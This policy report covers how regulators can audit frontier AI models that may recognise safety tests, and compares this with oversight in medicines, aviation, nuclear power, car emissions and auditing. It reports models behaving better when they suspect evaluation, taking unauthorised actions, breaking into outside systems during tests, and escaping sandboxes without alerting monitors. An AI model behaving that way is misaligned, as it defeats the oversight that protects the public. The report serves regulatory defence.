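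None of the four groups were government inspectors, so a ministry's email address may not have the same effect. A regulator can check by sending identical prompts from an official account and an ordinary one. If the model treats 20% of requests from one account as suspicious and 27% from the other, about 570 prompts from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5 cents a prompt, both sets together would cost less than $60. If the regulator finds a difference, it should use ordinary accounts to test the public product.

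### Suppressing the signs of recognition

The most direct way to learn whether a model's pass depends on recognising the test is to remove that recognition and retest the model. Developers can do this by steering the model's activations. When Anthropic suppressed the signs of recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

Suppose an experimenter alters a model's activations to make it less aware of a test, and misconduct rises from 1% to 4% of runs. The original score then understated the less aware model's misconduct by a factor of four. But altering activations can also confuse a model, so the experimenter should check that random changes of the same size don't have a similar effect. If misconduct doesn't change, recognising the test may still affect the model's behaviour, because the model may represent that recognition in ways the experimenter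 didn't find.

All this requires white-box access, or a developer willing to run the experiment for the auditor. A regulator can do it alone only with open-weight models. Those models need it too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrates what outsiders miss. In one long simulated conversation, the model supported a user who had become dependent on it, declined to make major decisions for the user and recommended a therapist. The activations of an early version suggested that it thought it was being graded, although nobody had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the model seemed to think it was in a test and took an unauthorised action anyway. An auditor who saw only the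 outputs would see kindness in the first case and misconduct in the others, and would miss that the model may have suspected a test.

### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* contrasts this approach with the view of Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, that it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

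Auditing real conversations avoids most of the problem of models recognising artificial tests, though a model might still mistake some real conversations for tests. To protect users, the developer could run the auditor's screening program on its own servers and hand over only totals and a small random sample with names and other identifying details removed. The auditor should pick the sample. A regulator without legal powers could ask users to donate conversations, but criminals are unlikely to donate theirs.

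Developers can already search records on a large scale. After several Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its testing, training and other internal work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer decided which records to search.

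An auditor would also need to check the records that the first scan passed over. If the auditor read 3,000 of them at random and found no problems, up to 1 in 1,000, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still contain one. Automated screening can also miss misconduct by capable agents. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model), 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, 凤凰网科技 reports. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and the tested version had its safeguards switched off.

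Steinhardt's objection is right about a model that nobody has used yet. It is weaker if the developer releases the model in stages, since problems among the first thousand users can help the developer decide whether to admit the next million. It remains serious where a single misuse could be catastrophic.

### Studying incidents and testing capabilities

An incident shows what a model did when its actions had real consequences. Investigators can recreate it, change one detail at a time and try other models. Järviniemi and colleagues did this and found similar problems in models from several companies. A regulator with few staff can read the results and check whether a developer's repairs address the cause. But incidents are few, they are discovered unevenly, and someone may already have been harmed. They are also weak evidence of how often a problem occurs. Nine bad runs out of 43 are compatible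 with a true rate between about 10% and 36%, and that range applies only to that exercise.

Capability tests are less vulnerable to recognition than tests of tendencies. A model that writes working attack software in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognises the test. To hide that capability, it would have to underperform on purpose, which is harder than behaving well for a while. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's tests on biological and chemical weapons and hacking, and a grading model found no clear sign of it. This was a light check of visible text, and fine-tuning would be a stronger one.

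A regulator can then base its demands on what the model can do and require safeguards that would hold even if its tendencies were bad. But this approach treats models with good and bad tendencies alike. As more models cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, capability results will distinguish less between them, and the regulator will again want to know about their tendencies.

### Checking that the public model is the tested one

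Even a trustworthy test may have been run on a different version of the model from the one the public uses. METR (2026) based its advance assessment of Mythos 5.2 on an early version and recorded its observations on 23 September, more than six weeks before it published them. The public product can also contain more than one model. When the filters on Fable 5.1 block a request, an older model may take over the conversation. In about 720 automated investigations, Anthropic found that the switch made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, though the older models were also less able to help with anything dangerous.

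An outsider can compare the two versions without seeing the weights:

1. Before release, the evaluator sends the tested version a set of prompts that produce varied answers, many times each, and keeps the answers.
2. After release, the regulator sends the same prompts to the public product with the same settings.
3. It measures how much the two sets differ, for example in how often each answer appears.
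4. It mixes the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups, and repeats this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the real sets do, the two systems are probably not the same.

If the tested version gives a certain answer 50% of the time and the public version gives it 60% of the time, an auditor who collects about 390 answers from each has an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If the rates are 50% and 51%, the auditor needs about 39,000 answers from each for the same chance. Access to output probabilities would considerably reduce the number of answers needed.

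If the public version's answers differ from the saved ones, that doesn't show it is less safe. The developer may have added a filter or changed the standing instructions, and a logged-in account with a memory of past chats can give different answers from an API. Matching answers can't rule out a change that appears only in rare conditions, because the check covers only the prompts used. The check is most useful for giving a regulator a reason to ask the developer what has changed. A regulator that relies on another country's tests can run it if the foreign institute shares its saved answers.

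## How regulators in other industries gained or borrowed expertise

A regulator that relies on foreign tests has to check that the product sold in its own market is the same one that was tested abroad. Medicines regulators in poorer countries have done this for more than a decade. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power, car emissions and company audits have also had to oversee firms that knew far more than they did. Some borrowed expertise from abroad, some bought it, and some relied on outsiders or on legal threats.

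### Medicines

Around 70% of countries still have weak or inadequate systems for regulating medical products, according to PAHO (2025), the World Health Organization's office for the Americas. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections*, a study of East African regulators, reports that Burundi's agency has 33 staff, two of whom inspect factories, while neighbouring Tanzania has 92 inspectors.

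The World Health Organization (WHO) rates national regulators from maturity level 1 to 4. According to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system and level 4 an advanced one. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, regulators in 62 of WHO's 194 member states had reached level 3 or earned a place on WHO's list of trusted authorities.

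Progress has been slow since WHO began its programme to strengthen regulators in 1996. WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reports that the number of regulators at level 3 in WHO's African region rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025. In August 2026, Mozambique became the tenth country on the whole continent to reach that level. A coalition of WHO's partners counts more than $125 million invested across 38 countries, only part of what those countries and their donors have spent.

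Most countries can't wait that long for medicines, so in 2013 WHO introduced a way to borrow another regulator's work, called collaborative registration. Roldão Santos (2025), in *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*, describes how it works for a product that a trusted authority, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA), has already assessed:

1. The company sends the national regulator the same file that the trusted authority assessed.
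2. WHO gives the regulator that authority's assessment and inspection reports, without redactions, through a secure website.
3. The trusted authority confirms a summary of the product's quality, which the national regulator uses to check that the product is the same.
4. The national regulator makes its own decision within 90 working days. It has 30 working days to decide on any later change to the product.

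Participation is voluntary, and the national regulator still makes the decision, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*. By the end of 2025, countries had used the various forms of the procedure for 1,712 registrations.

The procedure is faster than the ordinary route, though estimates of the saving vary. In each year from 2021 to 2025, the median time for products that a trusted authority had assessed was between 76 and 131 working days, including the time companies took to answer questions. For products that WHO itself had assessed, Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* gives a median of 90 days, compared with about two years otherwise. In a survey that Roldão Santos cites, most regulators reported saving 180 days. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, and companies may choose the procedure for products they expect to pass easily.

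Zambia used a European assessment to approve lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days, and Zimbabwe did the same in 18. South Africa conducted its own review at the same time as the Europeans, which took it from March to the end of October 2025. Zambia saved months of work but couldn't start until the Europeans had finished, so it approved the drug on 4 November, only days after South Africa.

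Regulators using the procedure often miss its 90-day deadline. In 2025, they registered 67% of products assessed by trusted authorities on time, up from 46% the year before. For products assessed by WHO, the share fell from 69% to 53%. WHO's department also lost 35 experienced staff that year, after deep cuts in foreign aid. The cuts can't explain both trends, but they show the danger of many countries relying on one donor-dependent assessor.

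#### Joint reviews in Africa

Some African regulators share the work instead. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* reports that Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing medicines together in 2013 because they had large backlogs, struggled to keep staff and lacked the capacity to assess some products. Assessors from two countries lead each review, and a group from all the active members discusses their report. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* reports that the scheme had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, taking a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation.

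East African countries started a similar scheme in 2012. Mashingia reports in *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* that national assessment times for jointly assessed products fell from roughly 24 months to between 8 and 14 months by 2017. The median joint assessment took 372 days, including 170 that companies used to answer questions, which more assessors would not have shortened.

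When countries assessed medicines jointly, the main failure came after the experts had agreed, when each country still had to approve the product separately. National regulators were supposed to approve a recommended product within three months, but some took more than a year. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* found that many companies therefore preferred to apply to each country separately. *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* compared five authorities and found that all five far exceeded their 116-day target for granting authorisation. In southern Africa, companies still have to apply and pay in every country because no regional law allows a central approval, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*.

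#### Recognising each other's inspections

Even well-funded regulators have found it hard to trust each other's work. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never fully implemented the agreement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected the transition and first year of operation to cost about $10 million, including the cost of about 125 full-time staff, according to *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The FDA had criteria for judging whether a European system was equivalent to its own, but had not decided how to apply them.

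The FDA and European regulators tried again in 2014 to rely on each other's inspections. FDA experts watched European officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states, checked the inspectorates' rules on conflicts of interest and arranged to exchange confidential reports. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA approved the last inspectorate for human medicines in July 2019, 21 years after the first agreement. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in Europe by that December.

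The effect since then has been modest. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 61 partner inspections in the 2025 financial year, less than 5% of the 1,309 total. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported 198 partner inspections the year before. Since October 2025, European regulators have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries and postpone their own, which might shorten some approvals. A committee of the US National Academies found a surprising lack of data on whether such agreements work.

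Each side relies on the other's factual findings but still decides for itself which medicines to approve. Both also keep the right to inspect any factory themselves.

### Aviation

Most countries could not certify an airliner from scratch. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, they generally accept other countries' airworthiness certificates if those certificates meet common minimum standards. When a manufacturer develops a new type of aircraft, its home authority does most of the certification work, and other authorities review selected points before accepting the result. This avoids much duplicated work but makes other countries dependent on the home authority.

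The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees to certify many parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. About 1,500 employees were in this programme, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee investigation cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 after a certification process of about five years, and European regulators accepted it the same month. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials didn't know this. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

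An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. It found that Boeing had given information about the flight control system MCAS in fragments to FAA groups that didn't work together. The FAA had capable engineers, and Boeing's engineers had access to everything, but this wasn't enough because nobody in the FAA had a complete picture of how a familiar system had changed.

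Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's certificate but kept the power to decide for themselves. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. The European Union then did its own review and test flights. It allowed the aircraft to return in January 2021, two months after the United States, and added some conditions of its own.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that limits delegation. It requires the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions about critical systems. The law still allows delegation; ending it would require the FAA to hire many more engineers.

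### Nuclear power

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear power plants or regulator when it announced its nuclear policy in 2008. It created a regulator by law in 2009 and hired William Travers, a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to run it. Other foreign specialists and consultancies did much of the early technical work while Emirati staff trained.

The United Arab Emirates also made its regulator's job easier by ordering a design that South Korea had already reviewed. In December 2009, the UAE chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. Two reactors under construction in South Korea, Shin-Kori 3 and 4, served as the reference plant. The Emirati regulator could use the Korean safety review and concentrate on what was different at Barakah, such as warmer seawater, dust and the frequency of the electricity grid.

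The United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator spent 18 months reviewing the application to build the country's first two reactors, and issued the licence in July 2012. It licensed the first reactor to operate in February 2020, after reviewing an application of about 14,000 pages and carrying out more than 185 inspections. Getting from a policy to an operating licence took 12 years, even with money, foreign experts and a design that others had already reviewed.

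In 2013 South Korean authorities discovered that suppliers had falsified safety certificates for cables at the reference plant, Shin-Kori 3 and 4. Workers had to replace the cables, which delayed the plant. A regulator that had read only the Korean design review would have had no reason to suspect this, because the problem was with the parts rather than the design.

A country can invite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to send a team of senior foreign regulators to review its nuclear regulator. The team compares the country's laws, staffing and practices with the agency's safety standards and recommends improvements. The United Arab Emirates invited such a team in 2011, two years after creating its regulator, and later invited another to check what it had done about the recommendations.

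Peer reviewers can't force a government to follow their recommendations. In 2007, a peer review team visited Japan and recommended that it clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies, one of which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan had not resolved the problem when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011.

### Car emissions

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for about six years because their software detected when they were being tested. The tests took place in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and Volkswagen knew the pattern.

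The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how clean diesel cars sold in the United States were on real roads. It hired a small team at West Virginia University for $50,000 to $70,000, depending on the account. In 2013 the team put portable emissions-measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California, taking one of the Volkswagens as far as Seattle.

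On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other about 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the high readings weren't caused by the equipment or the roads. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them in a laboratory run by California's air regulator. Without seeing any of the cars' software, the team had shown that they behaved differently on the road. It couldn't tell why, and its 2014 report didn't accuse Volkswagen of cheating.

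Regulators needed legal power to establish the cause. California's regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated the software in a recall, but California tested the cars again and found that the excess emissions continued. The regulators then threatened not to approve the company's 2016 models for sale. In September 2015, about 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests. Researchers later found the code by examining copies of the cars' software.

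European authorities had an earlier warning but did much less with it. The European Commission's own research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. These measurements were as good a reason for suspicion as the American ones, but the regulators who could have investigated individual manufacturers didn't follow them up effectively, and nobody used them to threaten a carmaker's sales.

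### Financial audit

A 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. The board had enough skilled inspectors, but China refused to let them fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

Negotiation achieved little for years. The two sides agreed in 2013 to share documents for investigations, but the board found China's cooperation inadequate. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The fraud made the lack of inspections harder to defend, although inspections might not have caught it.

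In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The law threatened well over 100 Chinese companies. In August 2022 China agreed that the board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview staff. The board immediately tested the agreement by sending more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks.

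In December 2022, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board announced that it had obtained complete access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for the first time, 20 years after Congress gave the board its mandate. Its inspectors had examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven. The inspectors chose which audits to examine, so that rate may not hold for Chinese audits in general.

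### How frontier AI compares

Five differences between these industries and AI affect which of their methods a regulator can copy.

| Industry | Speed of change | Agreed standards | Suppliers | Secrecy | Can outsiders measure the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Slow; regulators approve important changes | Common application format and factory rules | Nearly 6,000 sites supply the US market | Regulators can share full reports in confidence | Poor quality, yes; rare side effects only after wide use |
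| Airliners | Years between new types | Detailed design rules | Two companies dominate large jets | Authorities share some design data | Often only after an accident |
| Nuclear power | Designs last for decades | International standards and national rules | A few reactor builders | Designs and security plans are confidential | Radiation, yes; the chance of an accident, no |
| Car emissions | Models last for years | A numerical limit | Dozens of carmakers | Software is secret | Yes, on an ordinary drive |
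| Financial audit | Yearly reports | Accounting and auditing rules | Four networks dominate | Some states restrict audit papers | Rarely, until a company fails |
| Frontier AI | New versions within months | Some shared tests, but few agreed limits | Five to ten leading developers | Weights, training methods and dangerous findings | Common faults, yes; hidden abilities, often not |

#### Speed

Ninety working days is about four months. The British institute estimates that AI hacking abilities double in little more than four months, so a regulator that took the full 90 days would often decide on a model that its developer had already replaced. Zambia's 12 days would be fast enough. On their second attempt, the EU and the United States took five years to check each other's inspectorates. An AI agreement based on today's tests would be useless after that long. Governments would do better to recognise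 particular tests and review them often than to certify a whole institute once.

Checking that the assessed product is the same as the one sold locally carries over well to AI and costs little. A foreign institute could attach a short summary to each assessment listing the model's version, standing instructions, filters, tools and computing limits, along with saved answers or, for an open-weight model, the file's fingerprint. A regulator could then quickly see whether the assessment covered the product its citizens use. In medicine, companies have to seek approval for important changes. Without a similar duty for AI developers, a regulator would have to discover the changes itself.

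The Emirati approach is too slow as a first response. A government could refuse to let a reactor start until its regulator was ready, but people can use a new AI model over the internet on the day it appears. Hiring experienced foreigners is still a good way to begin, and so is concentrating on how a new model differs from one that somebody else has examined. The falsified cable certificates are a reason to check some of the underlying evidence as well.

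#### Standards

The West Virginia team could compare its measurements with a legal limit that applied to every car. A regulator that finds that a model helps with 3% of dangerous requests has no agreed limit to compare that figure with, because developers still write most of their own. Countries can share measurements of AI models now, as the FDA and European inspectors share factual findings, but without agreed limits they aren't ready to accept each other's verdicts.

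IAEA-style peer review might help even before there are agreed limits for models, because it examines the regulator. A visiting team could check whether an AI institute tests its own graders, protects confidential reports and passes serious findings to someone who can act on them. Small countries would then know whose assessments deserve trust. However, the review wouldn't establish whether a particular model is safe, and a government could ignore the advice, as Japan's did.

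#### The number of suppliers

There are few frontier developers, so joint work is easier than in medicine. One team could visit all of them in a year, while the FDA inspects over 1,000 factories and still leaves most uninspected. But East Africa's experience suggests that governments should agree beforehand on what will happen after the joint team finishes. If ten countries share an AI audit and each then takes a year to respond, they will save money but not reduce the risk much.

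Having few suppliers also increases the danger of delegation. If every regulator relies on the same developer's internal tests, a mistake in those tests affects them all, as the FAA's mistake did with the 737 MAX. Regulators should still use developers' tests, since they could never repeat them all. But a regulator should insist that developers report changes to anything it has already accepted, and at least one of its specialists should see the evidence about the whole system. For an AI model, such a change might be a new tool or a longer time limit that lets it do much more than it could when the developer tested it.

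#### Secrecy

Medicines regulators routinely receive unredacted reports from abroad, so commercial secrecy alone is a poor reason to withhold such reports from AI regulators. Audit inspectors got complete papers even from a government that had called those papers state secrets. But AI reports can contain more dangerous information, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Developers could share most of a report through a secure website, as the WHO does, and let regulators read the most dangerous pages only on a supervised computer.

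#### Measuring harm from outside

The Volkswagen case is the most encouraging for a regulator with little money, and it resembles the problem of AI models that recognise tests. The researchers found the excess emissions because they measured ordinary driving, which the car's software didn't treat as a test. The nearest equivalent for AI is comparing a model's responses to ordinary accounts with its responses to official ones. A regulator should also test another company's model, as the researchers did with a BMW, to check that the method itself isn't producing the difference.

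But the Volkswagens exceeded the limit on almost every drive, so testing three cars was enough to raise suspicion. A model that rarely misbehaves could pass far more tests than a regulator can afford to run. A model could also hide capabilities it hasn't used yet, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring car exhaust. Outside measurement is therefore useful for finding common faults in a model's safeguards and behaviour, much less useful for finding rare misconduct, and hardly useful at all for finding concealed capabilities.

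#### The power to exclude

Volkswagen, and the Chinese government in the audit case, gave in when they risked losing access to the American market. The EU's AI Office has enough legal power to copy California's approach: take a suspicious measurement from outsiders, demand an explanation, test the repair and threaten to block sales if the explanation is inadequate.

A small country has little of this leverage on its own, but it could send its measurements to a larger regulator, as West Virginia's researchers did with California and the EPA. If it and its neighbours demand audit reports together, they should set a deadline, because years of requests to China had achieved little before Congress set one.
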